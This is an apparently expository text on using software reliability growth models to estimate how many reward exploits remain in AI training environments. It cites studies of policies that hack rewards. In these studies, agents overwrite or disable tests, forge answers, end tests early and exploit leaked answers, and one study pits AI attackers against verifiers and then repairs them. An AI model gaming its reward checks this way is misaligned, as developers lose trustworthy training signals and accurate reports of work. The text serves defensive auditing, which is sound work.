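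The choice of model matters a great deal to a team deciding when to stop auditing. For the last 10,000 of the 100,000 rollouts, the finite models forecast 0.04 new exploits and the logarithmic model forecasts 3. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) notes that models with a finite total number of faults assume that software can become fault-free in finite time. After all 100,000 rollouts, Goel and Okumoto's model gives a 96 percent chance that no exploits remain, while under the logarithmic model there are always more to find.

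The first 10,000 rollouts aren't enough to determine which forecast to trust. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, warns that a model that fits past failures well may not predict future ones well, and that no single formula is correct for all programs. A long-range forecast depends mostly on the assumed number of rare exploits, and a short record provides little evidence about that number.

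### What the models require of a training run

All four models depend on assumptions that their authors made about software and its testers. The table translates them for reward exploits.

| Assumption | Meaning for reward exploits | Models that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | The environment starts with a finite set of exploits, and nobody adds to it | Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Musa's basic model. Musa–Okumoto has no finite total but also leaves out additions |
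| Equal rates | The policy is as likely to find one exploit as any other | Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto, Musa's basic model |
| Independence | Finding or closing one exploit doesn't change the chance of finding another | All four |
| Immediate, perfect repair | Engineers close each exploit at its first rewarded use and create no new ones | Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto. Musa's two models allow late or imperfect repairs if analysts ignore repeats |
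| Stationary tester | The policy's chance of finding each exploit stays the same throughout training | All four |

The total number of exploits is unlikely to stay fixed in a large run. During the Avalon-M1 run, Zarov and colleagues repaired individual environments but also changed the shared development kit, the sandbox platform and the software that organizes the agents. One change to shared code can add or remove exploits in many environments at once. Repairing broken tasks can also add exploits. In TMax-15K, one of the open environments in that run, 982 tasks lacked programs they needed. Supplying those programs would make the tasks, and any exploits in them, usable.

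Equal discovery rates are even less plausible, because some leaks are harder to find than others. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-rebench V2, a set of software tasks, included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, so the policy saw them without searching. The MiMo coding environment had reference solutions on a separate branch of the code repository, where an agent would have to look for them.

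*Terminal Wrench* (2026) offers some broader evidence from more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, with agents told to look for exploits. The agents found at least one hack in 395 of the tasks. Each task had only about 22 trials on average, so the other 1,465 may have no exploits or only exploits too rare to appear in so few attempts. A finite model that assigns every exploit the same discovery rate can't describe both an exploit that shows up within 22 trials and one that takes thousands.

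Exploits are not independent when agents combine flaws. In 110 of the 419 reward-hacking episodes that *BenchShield* examined, the agent used one flaw to gain an opening and a different one to produce the reward. In 106 of those, the flaws belonged to different classes. Typically the agent gained control of something the grader trusted and then used it to feed the grader a false result. If the second flaw is reachable only through the first, repairing the first removes two exploits from the pool. Software faults can also interact. Miller mentions NASA experiments in which a program with two bugs failed more often than the summed failure rates of two versions with one bug each would predict.

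The repair assumption is easier to relax, since analysts can ignore repeat uses of a known exploit. This works only if leaving an exploit unrepaired doesn't slow the discovery of others. A policy that uses most of its rollouts on one known exploit has fewer left for finding the rest.

Some repairs also fail, and a variant of Jelinski and Moranda's model allows for this. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a study of outages in machine-learning services, gives its intensity, in the notation used here, as φ[N − p(i − 1)]. Here *p* has to be the probability that a repair works, because the formula reduces to the original model when *p* is 1, although the study describes it as the probability of imperfect debugging. If 80 percent of repairs worked in the example, the intensity after 20 attempted repairs would correspond to 24 open exploits instead of 20. This version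 counts a failure from a badly repaired fault as a new event, so an analyst using it would have to keep those repeats in the record.

Training is meant to change the policy, so the assumption of a stationary tester is unlikely to hold. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, hacked its rewards at a substantially higher rate. The study compared finished models, and a model that hacks more often doesn't necessarily find new exploits faster. Still, a per-exploit discovery rate measured on V3 would be a poor guide to R1-Zero's.

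According to Miller, if testing is random and unchanging and repairs are immediate and perfect, the discovery intensity can only fall, and it falls more and more slowly, whatever the mix of easy and obscure exploits. If a training log shows discoveries speeding up for long enough to rule out chance, at least one of these assumptions has failed, and no choice of *N*, *a* or θ will make any of the four models fit.

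## Estimating what remains from a short record

Even if all of Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions hold, an analyst has to estimate *N*, the total number of exploits, and φ, the per-exploit discovery rate, from a few discovery times. With eight discoveries, changing the time between two consecutive ones can raise the estimated number of exploits remaining from one to five.

### The likelihood and its maximum

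Let *tᵢ* be the amount of testing between discovery *i* − 1 and discovery *i*. The discovery intensity during that gap is φ(N − i + 1), so the gap has an exponential distribution with that rate. Multiplying the densities of all *n* gaps gives the *likelihood*, which measures how probable the record is for given values of *N* and φ:

L(N, φ) = ∏ φ(N − i + 1) exp(−φ(N − i + 1)tᵢ).

The maximum likelihood estimates are the values that make this product largest. Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, shows that the estimate of *N* depends on the gaps only through one number,

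P = Σ(i − 1)tᵢ / Σtᵢ.

This is the number of exploits already found, averaged over the testing time. For any given *N*, the best φ is n / [(N − P)Σtᵢ]. Substituting it into the likelihood and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n/(N − P),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The solution is rarely a whole number, so the estimate is whichever neighboring whole number has the higher likelihood. If the likelihood is already falling at N = n, the estimate is *n*, which means that no exploits remain.

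Littlewood and Verrall proved that the equation has a finite solution only if *P* is greater than (n − 1)/2. If discoveries came at a steady pace, the count would climb evenly from 0 to n − 1 and average (n − 1)/2. A higher average means that the count rose quickly and then slowed, so the gaps lengthened on the whole. In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer express the same condition as a requirement that a straight line fitted to the successive gaps slope upward. Otherwise the likelihood keeps rising as *N* grows and φ shrinks, and the best fit is a constant discovery intensity. Software that searches for the maximum may then fail to converge, which a user can mistake for a numerical fault.

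A hypothetical record has eight discoveries, with gaps of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 5 thousand rollouts. The gaps add up to 26 and Σ(i − 1)tᵢ is 118, so *P* is 4.54, which is above 3.5. At N = 9 the left side of the equation is 1.829 and the right side is 1.793. At N = 10 they are 1.429 and 1.465, so the two sides are equal at about N = 9.3. The best whole-number estimate is 9, which leaves one exploit to find.

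If only the last gap changes, from 5 to 1, *P* falls to 4.09 and the solution rises to 12.8. The best whole number is then 13, with five exploits remaining. A gap of 1,000 rollouts would be unremarkable under either estimate. If the original eight gaps are reordered from longest to shortest, *P* is 2.42 and the estimate is infinite. Gaps can shrink like this by chance alone, although a policy that is becoming more capable would also tend to produce shrinking gaps.

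### Fitting the Goel–Okumoto curve

Goel and Okumoto's model uses the discovery times themselves, measured from the start of testing, and the total testing time *T*. If *s̄* is the average discovery time, the maximum likelihood estimates of *a*, the expected total, and *b*, the per-exploit rate, satisfy

a = n / (1 − exp(−bT))

1/(bT) − 1/(exp(bT) − 1) = s̄/T.

The second equation gives *b*, and the first then gives *a*. As *b* grows from zero, the left side of the second equation falls from one half toward zero. The estimates are therefore finite only if the average discovery time is less than half the total testing time (Jean, 1998, *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability*).

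Jelinski and Moranda's model has a slightly looser condition. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh's *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem* requires the n discovery times in a run of fixed length T to add up to less than T(n + 1)/2. With eight discoveries, the average discovery time can be as late as 56 percent of the way through the run.

The table gives both fits for the three records. Its last row adds 10,000 rollouts without a discovery to the end of the first record.

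| Gaps (thousands of rollouts) | Jelinski–Moranda total | Goel–Okumoto total | New exploits expected in the next 10,000 rollouts (J–M, G–O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 5 | 9 | 14.3 | 0.5, 1.7 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 1 | 13 | 62.7 | 1.7, 3.3 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 3.1, 3.1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 5, then 10 with no discovery | 8 | 8.7 | 0, 0.4 |

The short-term forecasts vary much less than the totals. In the second row, the models' forecasts differ by about 50 exploits for the total but by fewer than two for the next 10,000 rollouts. A model that estimates a total in the dozens also estimates a very low discovery rate for each exploit, and the two errors largely cancel over a short forecast period.

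The models have the same average curve, but their estimates differ because they treat the number of exploits found differently. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the likelihood includes the binomial probability of finding exactly *n* exploits out of *N*. That probability can reach 1 if *N* = *n* and discovery is certain, but it can't exceed 0.39 for eight out of nine or 0.14 for eight out of a very large number, so this term favors small totals. In Goel and Okumoto's model, the count has a Poisson distribution whose mean can equal *n* for any *b*, so only the discovery times determine *b*.

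Goel and Okumoto's model gives an infinite estimate of the total number of faults more often than Jelinski and Moranda's. Jean simulated 2,000 runs with an average of 15 faults, of which testing found about half. Goel and Okumoto's model gave an infinite total in 578 runs, and Jelinski and Moranda's in 227. With an average of 200 faults, the numbers fell to 43 and 34. Jean also used failure data from a word-processing system. The first 22 failures gave an estimated total of −6 when the calculation allowed negative values, while all 278 failures gave 402.

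The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem. After the quiet 10,000 rollouts, Jelinski and Moranda's model estimates that no exploits remain. But if the earlier estimate of nine was right, the last exploit had an even chance of going undiscovered that long. Littlewood and Sofer found the same behavior in one of Musa's software projects. From the 25th failure to the 38th, the estimated total equaled the number already found, so each fit implied that no faults remained, even though failures kept occurring.

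### Why more testing does not remove the error

An estimator is *consistent* if it settles on the true value as data accumulate. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001), from Bell Labs, proves that the maximum likelihood estimates of *a* and *b* are not consistent as testing continues. In *On inconsistency of estimators of parameters of non-homogeneous Poisson process models* (2008), Nayak, Bose and Kundu extend the result to every Poisson model with a finite expected total and to any estimation method.

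Extra testing eventually stops producing discoveries, so it cannot keep improving the estimates. Suppose *a* is 40 but this environment happens to have 46 exploits. After unlimited testing, the analyst has 46 discovery times and estimates *a* as 46, and no further discoveries can correct that estimate. The estimate of *b* also rests on those 46 times, which leaves a typical error of about 15 percent.

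A team interested in only one environment needs the actual number of exploits in it, so the failure to learn *a* matters less than it seems. Finkelstein and colleagues prove that the estimate of *N* in Jelinski and Moranda's model settles on the true value, although the estimate of the discovery rate does not. But the estimate of *N* settles only once testing has found practically every exploit, when the team no longer needs a forecast. The failure to learn *a* is more serious for anyone who wants to use the fitted value to predict how many exploits a new environment will have.

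The estimates do converge to the true values, with errors that approach a normal distribution, when the testing time is fixed and the number of faults grows (Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen, *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*). Van Pul (1992), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Class of Statistical Models in Software Reliability*, extends this approach to a wider class of models. These results justify the usual standard errors for a program with hundreds of faults, but not for an environment with eight discoveries.

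### How wide the intervals are

A *profile likelihood* interval shows which other totals, *N*, fit almost as well as the best one. For each *N*, the analyst uses the best-fitting φ and compares the resulting likelihood with the overall maximum. A 95 percent interval includes every *N* whose likelihood is at least 15 percent of that maximum.

For the first record, a total of 10 has 99 percent of the maximum likelihood, a total of 14 has 82 percent, and an infinite total still has 43 percent. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 8 to infinity, and even the 50 percent interval runs from 8 to 14. Adding the 10,000 rollouts with no new discoveries shrinks the 95 percent interval to 8 through 15 but lowers the estimated number remaining only from one to zero, so reporting the estimates alone would greatly understate how informative those rollouts are.

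The cut-off of 15 percent comes from large-sample theory, and eight discoveries are hardly a large sample. Spreij's method avoids the approximation for records that end at a discovery. Doubling every gap would leave *P* unchanged, so the distribution of *P* depends on *N* but not on φ, and Spreij derives it exactly. The upper limit for *N* is the largest total that would still produce a *P* as high as the observed one with reasonable probability.

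With infinitely many exploits, eight discoveries would give a *P* of 4.54 or more about 9 percent of the time, so the first record has no finite upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At 90 percent the limit is about 95 exploits, and at 70 percent it is 11. For runs that end at a fixed time, Finkelstein and colleagues construct intervals with guaranteed coverage. They bound the discovery rate and then use those bounds to limit *N*, which makes the intervals wider than necessary.

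Spreij also applied the method to failures from an automation project at the Dutch Aerospace Laboratory. The estimated total was 123 after 10 failures, 16 after 14 and 111 after 20. At 14 failures, the 95 percent upper limit was 60, a sign that the estimate of 16 might be too low. After 40 failures, the estimate was 47, with an upper limit of 69.

Many statistical packages report a symmetric interval of roughly two standard errors on each side of the estimate. Jean plotted the likelihood for a project with 86 failures and found that the combinations of *a* and *b* that fit well formed a banana-shaped region. A symmetric interval is misleading for such a region because a large total with a low discovery rate can fit nearly as well as a smaller total with a higher rate, and the problem is worse with only eight discoveries.

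### What a prior adds

Bayesian methods combine the likelihood with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed before seeing the record. The result, called the *posterior*, gives a probability for every possible number of remaining exploits. Even when the maximum likelihood estimate of that number is zero, the posterior gives the probability that no exploits remain.

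In *Inference and prediction for a general order statistic model*, Raftery (1986) uses a deliberately vague prior in which the probability of a total *N* is proportional to 1/(N(N − 1)). Applied to the first record, this prior gives a 14 percent chance that no exploits remain, a median of four remaining, and about a 5 percent chance that more than 75 remain. Raftery considers such ranges more useful than single estimates, which tend to perform badly.

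An informative prior can narrow the range considerably. Suppose similar environments had averaged 12 exploits, and the analyst uses a Poisson prior with that mean for *N* and a vague prior for φ. The median number remaining is still four, but the 95th percentile drops from over 75 to 10. If similar environments had averaged 30, the same record would give a median of about 22 remaining. In both cases, the median is almost exactly the prior mean minus the eight exploits already found, so the record does little to correct a mistaken prior.

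Such a prior can come from earlier environments or from the people who built this one. Quigley and Walls, in *Confidence Intervals for Reliability Growth Models with Small Sample Sizes*, asked engineers to list their concerns about the design of an electronic system before testing began, and turned the answers into a Poisson prior for the number of faults. They estimated the discovery rate from the failures alone, because they thought engineers could judge what faults might exist better than how quickly testing would find them. Testing then found four faults. The estimated chance of finding another within 1,000 hours looked satisfactory, but its lower limit did not, so the project manager decided to make the test harsher. The builders of a training environment could similarly list the files a policy might reach and the checks it might exploit.

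Littlewood and Sofer place priors on the starting intensity, *Nφ*, and on *φ*. A record from early testing is reasonably informative about the starting intensity. To estimate *N*, one must extend the downward line of intensities to zero, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the estimate. Using flat priors on both quantities, they compared predictions of the next failure on several of Musa's data sets. The Bayesian version predicted better than maximum likelihood every time, especially where the maximum likelihood estimate implied that no faults remained. The more cautious journal version, *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model*, calls the method "sometimes an improvement" and recommends great caution in using either the Bayesian or the maximum likelihood version.

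Both versions tended to make the software look more reliable than it was. Littlewood and Sofer attribute this to the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find, which a prior on *N* leaves in place. Because early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones, a straight line fitted to the whole record reaches zero too soon. Raftery's results support this explanation. For a program with 107 recorded failures, the model with equal, constant discovery rates gave a 95 percent probability that no faults remained, while a model in which faults could become harder to find during testing gave 27 percent. Eight of those failures came after the first 99. Based on the first 99 alone, the equal-rate model gave less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of eight or more further failures, and the alternative gave 18 percent.

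### Counting repeat uses

Repeat uses of known exploits contain information that the discovery times leave out. If a policy has used most of the known exploits several times, few others with similar discovery rates are likely to remain. If it has used nearly all of them only once, there may be many more. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from recaptures.

*Software Reliability Modeling with Periodic Debugging Schedule* (Das, Dewanji and colleagues, 2013) fits a model of this kind to software that programmers repair only at scheduled times. Until the next repair, each known fault can keep causing failures. One repeat failure is enough to make the estimated total number of faults finite. In simulations with 100 faults, of which testing found about 80 percent, the average standard error was 11.1 with ten repair dates and 6.5 when all repairs waited until the end.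 Hayakawa and Yip also report a notable improvement when records include repeat failures instead of dropping each fault after its first failure.

If nobody repairs the eight exploits in the first record and the policy uses them 12 times in all, the estimated total is 12. If it uses them 16 times, the estimate is 9. These estimates depend only on the counts, so the order of the gaps no longer matters. They are valid only if the policy uses each exploit at the same rate before and after its discovery. Training rewards each use, so the number of repeats is likely to be too high and the estimated total too low. Counting only uses in rollouts from a frozen copy of the policy would avoid that error, but would require separate testing.

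Das and colleagues also tested their estimates on faults whose chance of causing a failure changed slightly over time. With 100 faults, 40 percent of them still hidden, the estimated total averaged 84 when the chance declined and 125 when it rose. When it declined, the 95 percent intervals contained the true total only 54 percent of the time. Repeats therefore reduce random error but don't correct the error caused by a wrong model.

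### Pooling many environments

A large training run may include hundreds of environments with only a few discoveries each. An analyst can fit their records jointly with a *hierarchical model*, in which each environment has its own number of exploits and its own discovery rate, both drawn from shared distributions. The analyst estimates those distributions from the combined records and uses them as the prior for each environment.

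Pooling records across environments overcomes the limit that Nayak and colleagues identified, because each new environment adds new exploits. Suppose every environment followed the Goel–Okumoto model fitted to the first record, with an expected total of 14.3 exploits. The standard error of the estimated total would be slightly larger than the total itself with one environment, but about 15 percent of it with 50, provided they all shared the same *a* and *b*. The number of exploits left to find in any one environment would still vary by chance around an average of about six.

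Real environments probably differ too much to share a single *a*, since most tasks in the *Terminal Wrench* trials yielded no hacks. A negative binomial distribution lets the expected total vary between environments. *A sequential Bayesian generalization of the Jelinski–Moranda software reliability model* (2006) uses this distribution for the number of faults remaining in one program and updates the forecast as testing proceeds.

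With the negative binomial distribution, the number of exploits already found in an environment helps predict how many remain. Suppose environments average 10 exploits, with a standard deviation of about 8, and testing has found half of all exploits. If every environment had the same expected total, the forecast would be five remaining in each, however many the policy had found there. With the negative binomial, the forecast is 1.4 remaining where the policy has found none, 5 where it has found five, and 10 where it has found twelve. Environments without discoveries have to stay in the data, or the estimated average will be too high. An environment without discoveries would get an estimate of zero exploits if it were fitted alone.

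The hierarchical model assumes that the environments are comparable and that their discoveries are independent once the shared distributions are known. It is doubtful that the environments are comparable if the pool mixes short mathematics problems with software tasks that take hours. The analyst could fit separate distributions to each type, but each fit would then use fewer discoveries. Discoveries are not independent when environments share code or when a policy learns a trick in one environment and tries it in the next. The Avalon-M1 answer leaks, for example, may look like 60 separate discoveries but provide much less information than 60 unrelated ones. If the model doesn't account for this dependence, its intervals will be too narrow.

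## Unequal and linked exploits

The equal-rate models can badly underestimate how many exploits remain, even in what should be the easiest case for a growth model, a stationary tester whose chance of finding each exploit never changes. Discovery slows after the easy exploits are found, and under these models a slowdown implies that few are left. Repairs cause a separate problem, since one repair can close several exploits, close none, or make a hidden one reachable.

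### An environment with easy and hard exploits

Suppose an environment has 20 easy exploits and 20 hard ones. The policy has a 50 percent chance of finding each easy exploit within 2,000 rollouts, but needs 50,000 rollouts for the same chance of finding each hard one. After 10,000 rollouts it will have found, on average, 19.4 of the easy exploits and 2.6 of the hard ones, for a total of 22, leaving 18 undiscovered.

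A typical record from this environment has 22 discoveries at an average time of about 2,840 rollouts. Goel and Okumoto's model, fitted to that record, estimates a total of 23.2 exploits, which leaves about one to find. Jelinski and Moranda's model estimates 22, which leaves none.

| Stretch of training | New exploits expected | Goel–Okumoto fit |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 rollouts | 22.0 | 22.0 |
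| 10,000 to 20,000 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Total by 100,000 | 35.0 | 23.2 |

The analyst would have no warning of this error. Throughout the first 10,000 rollouts, the fitted curve stays within a quarter of an exploit of the true average curve, while chance typically moves the count by about two exploits in either direction. A goodness-of-fit test would be very unlikely to distinguish the two curves. The short forecast is too low by fewer than two exploits, which a repair team could probably handle, but the long forecast misses almost all the exploits still to be found.

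### Littlewood's model

In 1980 Bev Littlewood proposed a model that drops the assumption of equal rates. He argued, in van Pul's summary, that larger faults produce failures earlier than smaller ones. In the model, each exploit has its own discovery rate, drawn from a gamma distribution over positive values. The shape parameter α controls how unequal the rates are, and a small α gives a few high rates and many low ones. The parameter β sets the scale, and the average rate is α/β.

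An exploit that has survived *t* rollouts is probably one of the harder ones. The chance of surviving that long at rate φ is exp(−φt). Multiplying the gamma density, which is proportional to φ^(α−1) exp(−βφ), by this chance gives φ^(α−1) exp(−(β + t)φ). This is another gamma distribution with the same shape, and its average is α/(β + t). If the policy has found *n* of *N* exploits, the discovery intensity is therefore

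α(N − n)/(β + t).

In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the intensity falls only when the policy finds an exploit, but in Littlewood's it also falls between discoveries, because each rollout without a new exploit is evidence that the remaining ones are hard to find. The expected number found by time *t* in Littlewood's model is N(1 − (β/(β + t))^α). As α and β grow with α/β fixed, the exploits' discovery rates approach a common value and the model approaches Jelinski and Moranda's.

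Unequal discovery rates make a large difference in the earlier example, where the policy finds half of 40 exploits in 10,000 rollouts. With a shape of one half, β must be about 3,333 rollouts to match that result. The intensity starts at 6 exploits per 1,000 rollouts, about twice the equal-rate figure, and falls to 0.75 by 10,000 rollouts, about half the equal-rate figure at that point. After 100,000 rollouts, the expected number of exploits remaining is about seven, compared with 0.04 under equal rates.

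An analyst has to estimate the shape from the record, though, and a short record gives little information about it. Van Pul fitted Littlewood's model to 43 failures of an information system for registering aircraft movements. The best fit was the limiting case with equal rates, and the estimated total was 44 faults, the same as in Jelinski and Moranda's model. Van Pul cautioned that the number of faults was too small for accurate predictions, so such a fit doesn't show that the faults were equally easy to find.

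Littlewood's model also underestimates the total in the two-class example. When matched to the expected counts at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 rollouts, it implies about 24 exploits, only one more than the equal-rate fit and 16 too few. The model assumes that rates follow a gamma distribution, which has a single hump or a smooth decline, but the rates in the example form two separate groups. Almost all the early discoveries come from the easy group, so the model extends that group's pattern to the rest.

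### Why different mixtures fit the same early record

Miller treated all of these models as special cases of one in which each exploit *i* has its own constant discovery rate λᵢ, and the only restriction on the rates is that their sum is finite. The expected number of exploits found by time *t* is Σ(1 − exp(−λᵢt)), and the expected discovery intensity is Σλᵢ exp(−λᵢt). The complete intensity curve would determine every rate, but an analyst has only one noisy record of a limited run, and very different lists of rates can produce nearly the same curve over that period.

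The models change gradually into one another as the shape parameter of the gamma distribution falls. A very large shape gives equal rates, and smaller positive shapes give Littlewood's model. At zero the curve becomes Musa and Okumoto's logarithm, and between zero and minus one it grows even faster. The expected total is finite for shapes above zero and infinite otherwise, but over any limited run, curves just above and just below zero look almost the same. Miller concluded that failure data from a finite interval contain no sharp boundary between finite and infinite models. A Musa–Okumoto curve might even fit better than Littlewood's when Littlewood's is the true model.

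*Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) compares a straight line, with a constant rate of one failure every two units of time, with a logarithmic curve. By time 100, the two models predict 50 and 47 failures, and the failure record Miller plotted fluctuates by more than that difference. Miller generated the record from the straight line, but thought both models would probably pass a statistical test. Over the next 100 units, the straight line predicts 50 more failures and the logarithmic curve about 27.

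More information about the rates could narrow the choice, but a universal pattern is unlikely. Miller pointed out that if the fault rates in each of two modules fall by a constant ratio from one fault to the next, the rates in the combined program generally do not. The same is true of an environment built from separately written parts, such as a task, a sandbox and a verifier.

### IBM's failure records

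The best-known evidence of unequal rates in software comes from Ed Adams's 1984 paper *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, which reviewed the history of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems, where he worked. According to Hatton, around 2 percent of the faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third of all faults failed so rarely that they hardly mattered in practice. If the rates had been equal, 2 percent of the faults would have caused about 2 percent of the failures.

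Differences in how often faults appear slow the growth of reliability. Brady, Anderson and Ball note in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that in Adams's data the chance that the next test fails declined as k/t, where *t* is the number of tests so far and *k* is a constant. For a single fault, the decline is exponential, which is much faster. After *t* tests, faults with rates far above 1/t are mostly gone and those with rates far below 1/t seldom appear, so most discoveries involve faults with rates near 1/t. As testing continues, rarer faults take their place, and the individual exponentials add up to approximately k/t.

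If reward exploits followed this pattern, the expected wait for the next one would grow in proportion to the testing already done. Each tenfold increase in rollouts would yield about the same number of new exploits, so going from 100,000 to a million would produce about as many as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Musa and Okumoto's intensity takes the same form late in a run. Miller also reports Littlewood's observation that, in the software data Musa and Okumoto used, the current time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the total testing time.

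The expected intensity after *t* rollouts has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the mix of rates. An exploit with rate λ contributes λ exp(−λt) to it. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(2.718t). If the tester is stationary and repairs are immediate and perfect, the intensity from *N* exploits therefore can't exceed N/(2.718t). For 40 exploits after 10,000 rollouts, the bound is 1.47 new exploits per 1,000 rollouts. The true figure in the two-class example is 0.46, and the Goel–Okumoto fit gives 0.36. The bound is loose and requires an upper limit on *N*, but obscure exploits can't make it too low, as they can with the fit.

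Brady and colleagues warn, from their own work in software development, that after one team has tested a program until discoveries become scarce, another tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly. A bug's discovery rate therefore depends on the tester as well as the bug.

### Hints that take more work to use

Direct evidence from reinforcement learning shows that small differences between exploits can change how long a policy takes to use them. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. One version of the prompt stated the answer directly. The others replaced it with a calculation of one, two or three steps, so that 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3.

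With the direct hint, the policy reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each added step in the calculation delayed this, but all four versions eventually reached a similar reward, close to 1. All four leaked the answer and differed only in the work needed to use it. An audit that stopped early could have found the direct leak and missed the three-step one.

The experiment supports unequal discovery times but doesn't measure each exploit's discovery rate. Wang and colleagues plotted average reward, so the delays include both the time to discover an exploit and the time to learn it. They also trained a separate policy on each version. In an environment with all four hints, a policy already earning full reward from the direct hint would gain little by trying the others. How often the verifier rewards each exploit would also matter.

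### When one repair affects several exploits

The classical models assume that each discovery removes one exploit from the pool, but a real repair can remove more. If ten files leak the same answer and a single clean-up script deletes them all, one discovery removes ten exploits, nine of which the policy never found. A forecast made just before that repair would be too high.

Other repairs fail to remove the exploit. The patch may block one version but leave a close variant working, or engineers may reject it because it breaks honest solutions. Brady and colleagues describe a correction that multiplies the rate of fault removal by 0.85, so that about one discovery in seven does not reduce the number of faults. They trace this correction to Adams's paper.

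Repairing one exploit can also make another reachable. Suppose five exploits form a chain, and the policy can reach each one only after engineers have closed the one before. If each has a 50 percent chance of being found within 10,000 rollouts of becoming reachable, the average wait is about 14,400 rollouts for each. If all five had been reachable from the start, the average wait would have grown from 2,900 rollouts for the first discovery to 14,400 for the last. Because the waits in a chain show no trend, Jelinski and Moranda's model has a 50 percent chance of estimating an infinite total number of exploits after the fourth discovery, when only one is left.

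Chains like this occur in practice. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had one AI model alternate between attacking a verifier and repairing it. In a task based on Astropy, an astronomy library, the first repair stopped the attacker from replacing the tests. The attacker then disabled a function the tests relied on. When a repair supplied a new function, the attacker tampered with that too. Later attacks forged answers for the test cases or ended the tests early, and each led to another repair.

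Some exploits in such a sequence become possible only because of an earlier repair. Others were available all along, but the attacker did not need them while an easier one worked. One task in the study, which asked for a virtual display, had three independent exploits from the start, and closing one could leave the other two open. The procedure sends at most one successful exploit to repair in each round, however many the environment contains. A plot of exploits against rounds would therefore rise in a nearly straight line and then stop, giving little indication of how many there were. Recording the number of attempts before each success would be more informative.

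Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a single repair is enough if the attacker first collects up to 15 successful attacks on an unchanged environment. On the Astropy task, a stronger model that could read the verifier's code succeeded in all three attempts after the single repair, and in none of three after round-by-round repair. Across all tasks, round-by-round repair also left fewer successful attacks, but the two methods used different amounts of computing, which could explain part of the gap.

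Discoveries can also be linked across environments. KernelBench is a set of tasks that involve writing faster graphics-processor code. Because the tasks share an evaluation structure, the study passed notes on attacks and repairs from one task to the others. An exploit found in one task then became easier to find in the rest, which violates the assumption that discoveries are independent.

### Fifteen rounds of attack and repair

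The main experiment used 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weaker model, was both attacker and fixer. Before the first round, an automatic procedure moved the verifier into a separate sandbox and copied over only the agent's expected output files. Luna then had up to 15 rounds on each task. In each round it could read the verifier's code and had up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the work. After a successful attack, it wrote a repair.

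A repair had to pass three checks. A reviewing model looked for weakened or hidden tests, stored honest solutions had to keep earning the reward, and a fresh agent had to solve the repaired task. In a task that asked for an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions still earned the reward after one repair, but the repair left out a file that a new honest solution needed, which blocked that solution. Honest attempts earned the reward 93.1 percent of the time before hardening, 91.2 percent with the full method, and 71.2 percent without any of the checks.

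To measure what remained, Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that had taken no part in the repairs, three attempts to cheat on each task. A third model had to confirm that each rewarded attempt was a hack. In the *unhinted* condition, Opus 5 had only the task, the working environment and the instruction to cheat. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, fell from 69.9 percent in the original environments to 30.1 percent after the move to a separate sandbox, a single change that closed many exploits together. The rate was 18.3 percent after 2 rounds of repair, 13.1 percent after 5, 12.7 percent after 10 and 12.1 percent after 15.

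Nearly all of the improvement came in the first five rounds. The percentages correspond to 92 successes in 306 attempts at the start, 40 after round 5 and 37 after round 15. The number of tasks on which Opus 5 succeeded at least once fell from 48 to 20 over the first five rounds, and to 18 over the next ten.

A task with no successes in three attempts may still have exploits. Across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA (a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks), Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. But an attacker with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt fails three times in a row about half the time. For KernelBench, GPT-5.6-Terra attacked and repaired the tasks. On one task, it made five accepted repairs and then failed to find an exploit in three attempts, so the procedure stopped and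 labeled the task "robust", but Opus 5 still found an exploit in it.

### Extrapolating from the first five rounds

These rates can illustrate how a growth curve goes wrong. If each attempt tests the environment at random and exploits are rare, an attempt's chance of success is close to the discovery intensity. This intensity declines exponentially in Goel and Okumoto's model, while in Musa and Okumoto's its reciprocal rises linearly, with 1/λ = 1/λ₀ + θt. The table shows least-squares fits of both forms to rounds 0, 2 and 5, using the logarithm of the success rate for the first and its reciprocal for the second. The forecasts are illustrative calculations from the published rates, not results of the study.

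In the *hinted* condition, Opus 5 also received descriptions of eight publicly known exploit strategies. In the *verifier-aware* condition, it received the verifier's code instead.

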